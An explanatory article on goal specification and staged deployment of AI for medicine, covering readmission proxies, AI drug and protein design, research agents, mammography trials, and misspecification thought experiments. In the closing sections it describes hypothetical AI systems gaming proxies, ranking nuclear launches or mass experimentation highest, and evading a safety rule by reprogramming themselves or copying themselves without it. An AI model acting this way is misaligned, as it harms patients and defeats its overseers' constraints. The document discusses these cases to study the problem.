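# Goal specification and staged deployment of AI systems on large problems such as disease

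## Background: learning systems, objectives and proxies

Goal specification means stating what an artificial intelligence (AI) system should achieve, in a form that a computer can act on. Staged deployment means releasing a system in steps of growing exposure or authority, where each step depends on evidence from the one before. No one can fully specify an aim as large as curing cancer or ending most disease, so an AI system applied to it works from an approximation. The people in charge have to decide how much to let the system do before they know how good that approximation is.

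### How a system learns to score well

A conventional program follows steps that a programmer wrote. Hospital software might contain a rule that puts every heart-failure patient over 80 on a list for a follow-up call, and anyone who dislikes the list can find the rule and change it. The maker of a learning system instead writes a measure of success and a procedure that adjusts the system's internal numbers, its parameters, until it scores well. The resulting behaviour is encoded in the parameters, of which a large system has billions, and no readable rule corresponds to it. In *If We Succeed*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) calls the wider habit of building machines around a fixed objective the "standard model", in which "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest". He points out that statisticians who minimise an expected loss and economists who maximise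 welfare work in the same way.

In supervised learning, the system receives past cases together with the right answers. For a hospital, the cases might be discharged patients, and the answer whether each of them came back within 90 days. Liu, Schechtman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Capacity Awareness to Minimize Hospital Readmissions*, give a simple version, in which the risk *r* that a patient of a certain type returns depends on the length of stay *ℓ* in days:

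ln( *r* / (1 − *r*) ) = *b*₁*ℓ* + *b*₀

Training means choosing *b*₀ and *b*₁ so that the predicted risks fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. A loss function measures the fit with a number that grows as the predictions get further from the outcomes. In this model *b*₁ is negative, because another day in hospital lowers the risk. Such a predictor changes nothing until somebody acts on it. *Beyond Prediction*, a survey of learning systems in health care by Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025), distinguishes asking what will happen from asking what should be done.

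In reinforcement learning, a system learns which actions to take. At each step it receives a description of the situation, called the state, and takes an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. In *Reinforcement Learning Assisted Oxygen Therapy for COVID-19 Patients Under Intensive Care* (2021), the state covers a patient's other illnesses, treatments and laboratory results, the action is an oxygen flow rate, and the reward is positive when the patient moves into a desirable condition and negative when the patient moves into an undesirable one. A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses an action in each state; here it assigns a flow rate to every patient state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total of rewards, E[*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …], where γ is usually a little below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Designers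 add up rewards over time because the benefits of treatment often appear late. Perera and colleagues describe designs that combine a short-term reward, such as one for an improved severity score, with a long-term reward for survival, which requires someone to choose how much weight each gets.

Developers first train a language model, the kind of very large network behind a chatbot, to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This produces fluent writing but no particular tendency towards helpful or true answers. They then train the model further on ratings. In a common arrangement, people compare pairs of answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict which answer a person would choose, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model until its answers earn high predicted ratings. Ratings can also come from another language model that grades answers against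 written criteria, or from a program that checks whether a piece of code runs. When a model trained on people's choices predicts the ratings, it carries over the raters' mistakes. For example, if raters cannot tell a sound medical answer from a confident one, training will favour confident answers even when they are wrong.

### A hospital and its readmission rate

Suppose a hospital's managers want healthier patients and ask an AI system to lower the readmission rate, the share of discharged patients who are admitted again within 30 days. The *true objective* is what the people setting the task want, including what they did not think to say. Here it is healthier patients. The *specified objective* is what they give the system to pursue, which may be a reward function, a score, an instruction or a learned model of approval. Here it is the readmission rate, which is also a *proxy*, a measurable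 quantity that stands in for the true objective.

The readmission rate is a sensible proxy. Readmitted patients have more than twice the risk of death of other patients, according to *Electronic Health Record Interventions to Reduce Risk of Hospital Readmissions*, a pooled analysis of 116 randomised trials with 204,523 participants. The same analysis found that interventions built on electronic health records were associated with a 17% lower risk of readmission within 30 days, so hospitals can lower the rate by changing how they care for patients.

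The hospital model of Liu and colleagues has two daily penalties, one proportional to expected readmissions and another that rises with crowding on the wards. Without the crowding penalty, the best policy is to keep every patient for the maximum stay, since each extra day lowers the risk of readmission. No manager would want this, because managers take for granted that new patients will get a bed, an assumption the formula omits. A difference between the specified and true objectives is harmless if it leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. It is called *misspecification* when it changes which action ranks best, as it does here.

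The prices in an objective matter as much as its terms. *Data-pooling Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Healthcare Intervention* (2022) treats the weeks after discharge as a series of choices between a home visit, a phone call, a text message and doing nothing. Each week's cost is the price of any intervention plus a penalty multiplied by the probability of readmission. If, for example, a visit costs $200 and the penalty is $10,000, a visit is worth making, considering that week alone, only if it cuts the probability of readmission by more than two percentage points. A frightened patient whose risk would stay the same gets no visit, even if it would help in other ways.

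*Reward hacking* is scoring well on the specified objective in a way that defeats the true one. A hospital can lower its readmission rate by planning discharges better, but also by treating returning patients in the emergency department and sending them home, or by keeping them in a bed "under observation", a billing category that the official US readmission measure leaves out. The rate also falls when patients die at home. Which of these routes a system finds depends partly on *optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard and how widely it searches for actions that score well. A manager may compare a handful of discharge plans, while software that compares millions of policies and is allowed to change billing categories will find observation stays if they are the easiest way to lower the rate.

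The United States has tried something similar with people instead of software. In 2012 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began to cut payments by up to 3% to hospitals with more readmissions than expected. *Hospital revisits within 30 days after discharge for medical conditions* (Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues, 2019) counted every kind of return after some 3 million stays for heart failure, heart attack or pneumonia between 2012 and 2015. Per 100 discharges, readmissions fell by 0.023 a month, while emergency visits rose by 0.023 and observation stays by 0.022, so total returns went up. More than a third of all returns were of kinds that the official measure does not count.

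Those trends cover only the illnesses that carried a penalty, so it is hard to isolate the penalty's effect. Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, added a comparison group of other illnesses. When they counted observation stays as hospital stays, the fall in readmissions for the penalised illnesses shrank from 1.48 to 0.66 percentage points, and those illnesses no longer did better than the comparison group.

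Researchers disagree about whether hospitals did this deliberately. Wadhera and colleagues suspect that hospitals and clinicians worked harder to treat returning patients without admitting them. Sheehy, Locke and colleagues (2023), in *Health care policy that relies on poor measurement is ineffective*, report that Congress's advisory commission on Medicare looked for a shift into observation to avoid penalties and did not find one. They attribute the growth in observation to shorter hospital stays and changes in Medicare's billing rules. Observation stays also became more common for illnesses without a penalty, which supports their explanation. But a proxy can diverge from its target without anyone gaming it, and a system that learned from this one would have been rewarded for a change in billing.

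The evidence on deaths is less settled. Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, found that deaths within 30 days of discharge rose faster for heart failure and pneumonia after the programme began, mainly among patients who had not been readmitted. This could happen if hospitals were turning sick people away. Yet the same researchers found no significant increase in deaths within 45 days of the original admission. Another cohort study, *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality*, found that deaths from the two illnesses were already rising before the programme began and that the trend did not change afterwards. On this evidence, the penalty may have done little for patients, but nobody has shown that it caused deaths. The penalty remains in force, and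 readmissions after sepsis will count towards it from fiscal year 2030, according to *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a fact sheet from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare.

### Why "end disease" is harder to specify than "win at chess"

"Win at chess" raises none of these difficulties. The rules determine who has won, a program can check the final position instantly, and both players accept the result. The goal of a board game is easy to state even when the number of possible positions makes the game hard to play. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions by Russell's figure, but the AlphaGo program still beat the world Go champion, Ke Jie, in 2017.

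Health, by contrast, has several components, including length of life, freedom from pain, the ability to walk or work, and clarity of mind. These can conflict, as when chemotherapy extends life by months but causes constant nausea. Any single score has to weight them, and people disagree about the weights. Russell lists patients, families, doctors, insurers, hospital systems and taxpayers as parties whose preferences bear on a treatment recommendation, and notes that these preferences are not available to the machine at the start of a case. People even disagree about what counts as a disease. Many Deaf people regard deafness as a way of life with its own language, and researchers argue over whether ageing is a disease.

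Results also arrive slowly. A game of chess is over in hours, while it might take decades to show that a drug prevents dementia. To shorten the wait, researchers add another proxy called a *surrogate endpoint*, a laboratory or short-term measure that a trial uses in place of how patients feel, function or survive.

Unlike a chess program, which can lose a million practice games without harming anyone, a hospital cannot send patients home at random to see who comes back. Liu and colleagues rule out such experiments on ethical grounds. A medical system must therefore learn from records, which contain outcomes only for the decisions doctors made. If a ward always keeps a certain group of patients for five days, its data do not show what would have happened after three days or seven. A predictor trained on those data can keep later discharges within the same narrow range, so evidence against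 it never accumulates. Liu and colleagues propose sending patients home until a target number remain in hospital, which lets lengths of stay vary with how busy the wards are. In simulations, some of them calibrated to one hospital's records, this cut the error in the risk estimates by 24% to 25% compared with existing approaches such as discharge at a fixed level of risk. Whether real wards would see the same gain is an open question.

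Patients' preferences also change with experience. Russell warns that a machine could gradually shift those preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy, and it would score well on its own objective by doing so.

### The phases of a drug trial

Staged deployment borrows from the way medicine tests drugs whose effects on people are uncertain. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Step 3* outlines four phases. In phase 1, researchers give a new drug to between 20 and 100 people over several months to learn what dose the body tolerates and which acute side effects appear. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients for as long as two years. It adds to the safety data but is too small to show whether the drug helps. Phase 3 tests whether it does in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years, which also reveals harms that are rarer or slower to appear. Phase 4 follows several thousand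 patients once the drug is on the market. About 70% of drugs advance from phase 1 and about a third of those advance from phase 2, so fewer than one in four of the drugs that enter human trials reach phase 3.

Regulators approve drugs without complete knowledge of them, but ordinarily not on the strength of a laboratory result alone. An AI system with a large medical aim presents a similar problem, except that people must also doubt whether they have specified the aim correctly. Russell sees very little chance that people can specify their objectives completely and correctly once systems leave the laboratory. If he is right, waiting for a perfect objective would mean waiting indefinitely, and the question is how to benefit from systems whose objectives people know to be imperfect.

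## How AI is applied to disease, and what limits progress

Researchers give AI systems small parts of the task of ending disease, such as predicting the shape of a protein or deciding which mammograms need a second look. Nobody has given a system the whole task. The smaller objectives are easier to state than "end disease", but the value of a good result depends on what the system was asked to do and who checked the answer.

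### Protein structure and design

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. Its developers trained it to reproduce shapes that laboratories had already measured. This specified objective is very close to the true one, because biologists want a predicted structure to place the atoms correctly.

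Independent assessors judged AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a contest held every two years. The organisers collect protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published, and ask entrants to predict them. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold 2 placed the backbone of a typical protein with an error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entry, according to the 2021 paper by John Jumper and colleagues. DeepMind has since released more than 200 million predicted structures, and AlphaFold 3 (2024) also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs.

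Later work uses AI to design new proteins. *Claude accelerates protein design*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes using its Claude language models to run existing design programs to produce binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a target, for 15 target molecules. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs and found working binders for 14 of the 15 targets. For at least four targets, the binding matched or exceeded the strongest on record. Each target could use up to $10,000 of computing. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that a later model made more than 30 open-source biology programs run about four times faster on average, which should lower that cost.

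Binding strength is a good objective for an AI system because a laboratory can measure it within weeks. But a protein that binds its target in a test tube may never reach the right tissue in a person, and even if it does, blocking the target may not help.

### Rentosertib, a drug designed with AI

In idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, scar tissue builds up in the lungs until breathing becomes difficult. Existing drugs slow the scarring but don't reverse it. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes how the biotechnology company used one AI system to rank proteins that might drive the disease and another to generate molecules that would block its chosen target, a protein called TNIK. The systems scored proteins on their links to the disease and molecules on their chemical properties, so trials had to test whether patients breathed better.

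The phase 2a trial, which mainly tested safety, randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Twelve of the 17 patients on placebo had at least one adverse event, compared with 15 of the 18 on the highest single dose. The trial drew attention for its results on forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that it rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.

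These groups were very small. The published 95% confidence intervals range from a gain of 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres on the drug, and from a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6 on placebo. A rough calculation puts the difference at 119 millilitres, give or take 130, so chance could explain the whole difference.

The phase 3 trial should settle the matter. It will compare rentosertib with placebo over 52 weeks in 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, and its main measure is the yearly decline in forced vital capacity. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in September and called this the first phase 3 trial of a "generative AI-driven" drug. Takeda had already reported in December 2025 that zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug found with physics simulations and machine learning, beat placebo in two phase 3 trials, so Insilico's claim depends on the word "generative". Because treatment lasts a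 year, full results cannot arrive before autumn 2027, and recruitment will probably delay them further.

### Research agents

A research agent is a system built on language models that carries out many steps of an investigation, such as reading papers, proposing hypotheses and analysing data. Users can give it a much broader goal than "predict this structure", which makes its success harder to judge.

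Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in 2025, takes a research goal that a scientist types in ordinary language. Copies of Google's Gemini model propose and criticise hypotheses, then compare them in pairs, and the system ranks them by Elo rating, the method used to rank chess players. The specified objective is therefore to win arguments judged by a language model, and a persuasive hypothesis can win without being true. For this reason, Google asked laboratories to test some of the top-ranked hypotheses. Suggested leukaemia drugs inhibited cancer cells in a dish, and suggested treatments for liver scarring showed effects in laboratory-grown liver tissue.

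A third test concerned how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years finding the answer and had not yet published it. After two days, the co-scientist's top hypothesis matched their finding that the DNA uses tails from different viruses. *New Scientist* later reported that the system had access to a 2023 paper from the same group that already described DNA using virus tails. Connecting that earlier finding to the open question was useful, but a smaller step than the comparison of two days with several years suggests.

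Robin, a 2025 system from the non-profit FutureHouse, also analyses experimental results and uses them to plan the next round. Its developers asked it for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed getting cells at the back of the eye to clear debris faster and suggested drugs that might do this. Researchers tested the drugs on cells, Robin analysed the data, and a second round identified ripasudil, already approved in Japan for glaucoma. The developers wanted to save people's sight, and Robin itself chose debris clearance in a dish as the proxy. The experiments went no further than cells, so they did not show whether the drug preserves vision.

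In September 2026 Anthropic made a stronger claim, that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026). CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes, and Anthropic hoped to find something comparable. It told Claude to search public DNA databases for "interesting" and uncharacterised reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Goel's *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (2026) reports that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and narrowed some 3,500 candidate systems to 20. One agent found an array of evenly spaced DNA repeats next to an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria, then searched the literature for earlier descriptions of it.

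Scientists already knew of the enzyme. Anthropic claims that the arrangement around it is new, meaning the repeats and an extra protein of unknown function, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Anthropic's own scientists then showed in the laboratory that cells copy the repeats into distinct short RNAs, as they do with CRISPR. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* notes that the work is an unreviewed preprint and that nobody knows what the system does. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks released by Anthropic.

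Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, doubts that Claude made the discovery alone. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the announced finding matched the team's work. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says he found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year ago, using the same experimental data that Anthropic says Claude located by itself. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and a manuscript, and he worries that Anthropic trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations,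 and that its biology team has no access to them.

Outsiders cannot inspect the training data, so they cannot determine where the idea came from. In Anthropic's favour, the DNA sequences are public, and a Stanford team independently described a comparable but distinct system, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But even if nothing leaked, Mestre's account weakens the claim of discovery. The agent checked for novelty by searching published papers, and absence from the literature is a proxy for being unknown to science that fails whenever a group has found something but not yet published it.

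### Breast cancer screening

The strongest evidence that AI improves care comes from a much narrower task, reading mammograms. MASAI, a trial in Sweden's public screening programme, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The software, Transpara, was trained on past mammograms to give each new one a cancer-risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the software also gave the radiologists decision support. Radiologists still decided whom to call back, and biopsies showed who had cancer.

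An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the difference narrowly missed statistical significance and that the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that in the whole trial detection rose by 29%, from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000, while the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

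The number of cancers found is an imperfect proxy for harm prevented, because some cancers detected by screening would never have caused symptoms. So the researchers also counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a 12% lower rate. The confidence interval ranged from 35% lower to 18% higher, which was enough to show that AI-supported screening was no worse by the trial's standard, but not that it was better. Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, but this figure also includes harmless cancers.

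The expert panel interprets the results as a real benefit because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is plausible, but the AI group had 1.4 more detected cancers per 1,000 women and only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. The rest of the extra cancers may be ones that a later screening would have caught or ones that would never have caused harm, and telling these apart will take longer follow-up. The saving in radiologists' time is much more certain than the benefit to patients.

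Newer software has not clearly solved the problem of missed cancers. When Norwegian researchers compared Transpara versions on past mammograms, the newer one gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share stayed at about 45%.

### The case that intelligence is the bottleneck

None of these systems has yet produced a new cure, as AI executives concede. "We haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world", Amodei wrote in a post quoted by Transformer's *Why AI won’t cure cancer anytime soon*. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He is describing systems more capable than today's, able to do nearly everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and directing laboratory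 work.

He argues that much of the progress in biology has come from a small number of broadly useful tools, and that people often invented them years after they became possible. Researchers first noticed CRISPR's repeats in 1987, but nobody turned the system into a programmable gene editor until 2012. If such delays come from a shortage of people able to make the connection, millions of capable AI researchers working in parallel should shorten them.

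Amodei accepts that cells grow at their own pace and that trials take time. But he thinks trials are slow partly because most new drugs work only slightly, and statistics supports him here. To detect an average difference *δ* between two groups, when patients' results vary with standard deviation *σ*, a trial needs roughly

*n* = 2( *z*₁ + *z*₂ )²*σ*² / *δ*²

patients in each group, where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are constants that set the acceptable risks of a false alarm and of a missed effect. Because *δ* is squared, a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many patients. A trial of 400 people becomes a trial of 100.

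Better predictions could also mean fewer drugs fail in clinical trials. A 2022 review by Duxin Sun and colleagues attributes 40% to 50% of these failures to a lack of benefit and about 30% to toxicity. In both cases researchers misjudged how a molecule would act in the human body, and a system that modeled biology more accurately might have helped them foresee the problem.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, is even more optimistic. In April 2025 he told *60 Minutes* that AI might help cure all disease within about a decade, and that designing a drug could take months or even weeks instead of years. Such plans can slip. In January 2025 he expected the first clinical trials from his own drug company, Isomorphic Labs, by the end of that year, but a year later he expected them by the end of 2026.

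### The case that biology, data and incentives bind first

Emilia Javorsky, a physician-scientist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, thinks this picture is wrong about what holds medicine back. In *AI vs Cancer*, she accepts that AI can speed up parts of cancer research. The institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* summarizes her argument that the complexity of biology, poor data and misaligned incentives are bigger obstacles than a lack of intelligence.

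The point about data is the hardest for Amodei to answer. If nobody has measured how a tumour changes during treatment, or studied why one patient responds and another does not, better reasoning about existing records will not supply the answer. Researchers have to take samples from patients over time. AlphaFold succeeded with the help of a public archive of carefully measured protein structures, which laboratories had built up over decades, and most of medicine has nothing comparable.

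Financial incentives can stop the development of a drug that works. *F Cancer*, by Marcus, quotes examples from Javorsky that include new antibiotics, which lose money because doctors must use them sparingly to avoid breeding resistance, and tanespimycin, a cancer drug that was difficult to make and had too little time left on its patent to justify further investment. A better molecule would not solve either problem. Sun and colleagues attribute only about 10% of clinical failures to commercial reasons and poor planning, but that share excludes drugs that companies never took into trials because they would not be profitable.

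David Ricks, the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, says in *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (Angelo, 2026) that current models are "not particularly good" at biology and chemistry because they learned from human language. He adds that predicting a protein's structure is perhaps a thousandth of the kinds of problem that drug discovery involves. Ricks wants more AI, but in the form of many narrow models trained on specialised data rather than general chatbots. The two approaches can overlap, since a general model got Anthropic's binder results by operating narrow ones.

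Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, agrees with Javorsky about incentives and calls Amodei's hope of doubling the human lifespan deluded. But he thinks Javorsky underrates how much the right algorithm matters. He believes beating cancer will take both economic reform and AI that can reason about chemistry and biology far better than today's systems can. In the near term, he expects modest gains from using AI to help with paperwork and with recruiting patients for trials.

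### What instantaneous discovery would save

In 2010, Steven Paul and colleagues at Eli Lilly published how long each stage of drug development typically takes after scientists have chosen a target in the body. These figures can be used to estimate how much time faster thinking alone could save, by supposing that an AI system could produce a finished molecule as soon as the target was chosen and that nothing else changed.

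| Stage | Typical length | With instantaneous discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and refining a molecule | 4.5 years | 0 |
| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 1 year | 1 year |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Regulatory review and launch | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| **Total** | **13.5 years** | **9 years** |

The drug would reach patients four and a half years sooner, cutting the total time by a third. That matters a great deal to people who would otherwise die waiting. But development would be only one and a half times as fast, and further improvements in discovery could not make it any faster. Angelo reports that Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, has suggested that AI could devise a cancer vaccine in 48 hours. On these figures, patients would still wait another nine years to get it.

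AI has already saved much of the time it could save in developing rentosertib. Insilico says it took about 18 months to get from choosing a target to a candidate molecule. The first phase 1 trial began in early 2022, and the first patient in phase 3 took a dose more than four years later.

The calculation leaves out two things that favour Amodei's view. It starts with a known target, but the search for a good target in a disease such as Alzheimer's has lasted decades, and AI might save far more time there. It also follows a single drug. If better predictions raised the share of drugs that get past phase 2 from about a third to two thirds, and later success rates stayed the same, the same number of phase 2 trials would yield twice as many medicines, even if each took just as long to develop.

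Trials can also become faster, as the COVID-19 vaccines showed. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, drawing on years of earlier coronavirus research, and US regulators authorised it that December. The vaccine's large effect helped, which is consistent with Amodei's argument. Overlapping trial phases, government funding for manufacturing before the results were in, and a virus so common that differences between the trial groups appeared within months also helped. Slow diseases do not allow such fast trials. A highly effective drug for lung fibrosis might need fewer patients, but researchers would still have to follow them for a year to measure how their lungs fare over that period.

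Hassabis's ten-year timeline therefore depends much more on trials than on discovery. If trials and approval still take about nine years, a drug must exist as a finished molecule in 2026 to reach patients by 2035.

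## Goal specification, tested on the instruction to cure cancer

The AI systems described so far had narrow tasks that people chose for them. To do more of the work, such a system needs a broader goal, and writers on AI often use "cure cancer" as their test case. Hardly anyone objects to the aim, but it is difficult to state it so that the action with the highest score is also one that people would want.

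### When an objective is misspecified

Goal specification covers the limits on how a system may pursue its objective as well as the objective itself. To define failure exactly, let *A* be the set of actions that a system can find and carry out. For each action *a*, let *U*(*a*) be how well it serves the true objective, and *S*(*a*) its score on the specified objective. The system picks the action with the highest *S*; call it *c*. The objective is misspecified for that system if another action in *A* would have served the true objective better than *c*. The loss is

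*L* = max *U*(*a*) − *U*(*c*)

where max *U*(*a*) is the best result that any action in *A* could have achieved.

Wrong scores do no harm if the best action still scores highest, but this is harder to ensure when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one treatment gives a patient five more years for certain, and another gives nine years or none with equal odds, an average of four and a half. A patient who cares about the average prefers the first. If the specified objective is the square of the years survived, it still ranks certain outcomes correctly, because more years always score higher. But the first treatment scores 25 and the second averages 40.5, so the system chooses the second. This is why Russell defines what people want as their preferences "among lotteries over complete futures", and not just among outcomes.

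Whether an objective is misspecified also depends on what the system can do. *Superintelligence FAQ* (Alexander, 2016), an introduction to the risks of machines far more intelligent than people, points out that an AI only as capable as a person would have to try to cure cancer the way a person would, by becoming a doctor or going into research. In an interview with Woodson (2020), Russell said that chess programs never think of bribing the referee because they are too stupid. An instruction that is safe for a weak system can therefore be misspecified for a strong one, whose set *A* contains actions that nobody considered when writing the instruction.

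Small failures don't require such cleverness. Dorsa Sadigh, a Stanford researcher, told Quanta Magazine that people say they want "collision avoidance" from a self-driving car, but that very safe cars drive too slowly and brake so often that passengers feel sick. She has been stuck behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind.

### Failures that a better objective would not fix

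Every instruction is incomplete, but this usually does no harm. A doctor who types "give her something for the pain" has not named a drug or mentioned the patient's codeine allergy. If the system checks the allergy list and asks about the dose, nothing has gone wrong. The gap becomes misspecification only if the system gives no weight to what the doctor left out, and so ignores the allergy when choosing a drug.

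Developers can also reward the right thing and get a system that has learned something else. In 2020, Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined software trained to find collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It did much better on images that showed a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The developers had rewarded it for finding collapsed lungs, but it had partly learned to find the tube, so it was weakest on untreated patients, who most needed the diagnosis. In systems that choose actions, researchers call the equivalent failure goal misgeneralisation. The remedy is to train on cases where the tube or the illness appears without the other, since rewriting the objective would not help.

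A system with the right goal can still act on a false belief. A hospital's dosing program might aim for exactly the drug level the doctors want. But if a nurse enters a patient's weight as 154, meaning pounds, and the program assumes kilograms, the patient will get 2.2 times the correct dose until someone corrects the record.

Deliberate misuse is a separate problem. As Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, it can begin with a system working exactly as intended. In 2022, scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, described how they had taken drug-design software that normally penalised toxic molecules and rewarded toxicity instead. In less than six hours, the software proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The scientists made none of them. More accurate specification would only make a malicious user more effective.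 Russell treats misuse as a problem of enforcement, and he is less hopeful about solving it.

### Where the thought experiment comes from

By 1960, programs that learned to play draughts could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) imagined a learning machine in charge of a "push-button war". Nobody could train it on real wars, so it would have to learn from a war game. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

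Wiener compared such machines to the magic in old stories, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener concluded that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

His warning applied to machines that act too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to intervene. His example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner could go bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. If the owner checked the stock every evening, the objective would be just as bad, but it would waste only one day's bottles.

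In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a superintelligent robot, programmed to make paper clips, that turns the whole world into a paper clip factory. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls this kind of failure *perverse instantiation*, which means meeting a goal's criteria in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. For example, a system told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent smiles. If its programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles.

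Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, applied the idea to cancer. He argues that nobody can give the system every step, because anyone who knew the steps could cure cancer without it. The programmers must instead give it a final goal and some way to choose between strategies. Suppose one line of research is very likely to cure half of all cancers, and another is moderately likely to cure 90%. To choose, the system has to compare how much cancer each would eliminate, how fast, and how likely each is to work. But if those are the only criteria, launching the world's nuclear missiles scores higher than either line of research, because killing everyone who could have cancer would eliminate it completely, almost at once and with near certainty.

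Russell's favourite comparison is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. As Russell told it to Woodson, the gods play the part of the machine, and Midas "got exactly what he asked for" before dying in misery and starvation. MindStudio's *Stuart Russell's Cancer Cure Thought Experiment* retells a version of Russell's cancer example, in which an AI told to cure cancer might experiment on millions of people because that is the fastest way to find a cure.

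Russell's example is harder to dismiss than Alexander's missiles. Someone could answer Alexander that a sensible definition of "cure" would exclude killing the patients. In Russell's example, the system finds a genuine cure, but the objective fails because it leaves out what happens to people during the search.

These stories establish that a certain action would rank first under a certain objective, but they are not evidence that a system will take that action. Someone would still have to explain how a cancer research system got access to nuclear weapons and why nobody stopped it. Sienicki and Sienicki insist on separating these claims, because evidence for one step in a chain of events does not automatically support the rest.

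### Patching the objective

Suppose the first attempt is "minimise the number of people with cancer". Alexander's missiles would fully meet this goal, as would any other way of leaving nobody alive. The obvious fix is to add "without killing anyone".

This removes the missiles from the list of permitted actions if the rule holds. Alexander doubts that it would, because the system still ranks the forbidden action first and so has a strong incentive to find a way around the rule. It might reprogram itself or build a copy that lacks the rule. Those escapes require a very capable system with access to its own code, but his objection that the word "killing" is vague does not. Someone could argue that when a person releases a deadly virus, only the virus kills anyone. A stricter rule against *causing* any death would forbid a real cure, because among a million people saved, one will probably go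 on to commit murder.

Ordinary medicine has the same difficulty. A preventive vaccine that causes a fatal reaction in one person in 100,000 would kill about 1,000 people if given to 100 million, but it might save far more. An absolute ban on causing death would rule it out. To allow it, someone has to specify how many lives the vaccine must save for each death it causes, and choosing the wrong number would misspecify the goal again.

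The rule also permits terrible things that kill nobody. A system could sterilise everyone, and cancer would disappear with the last generation. It could remove healthy breasts, prostates and colons before tumours formed. The next patch therefore forbids the system from doing anything to people without their consent.

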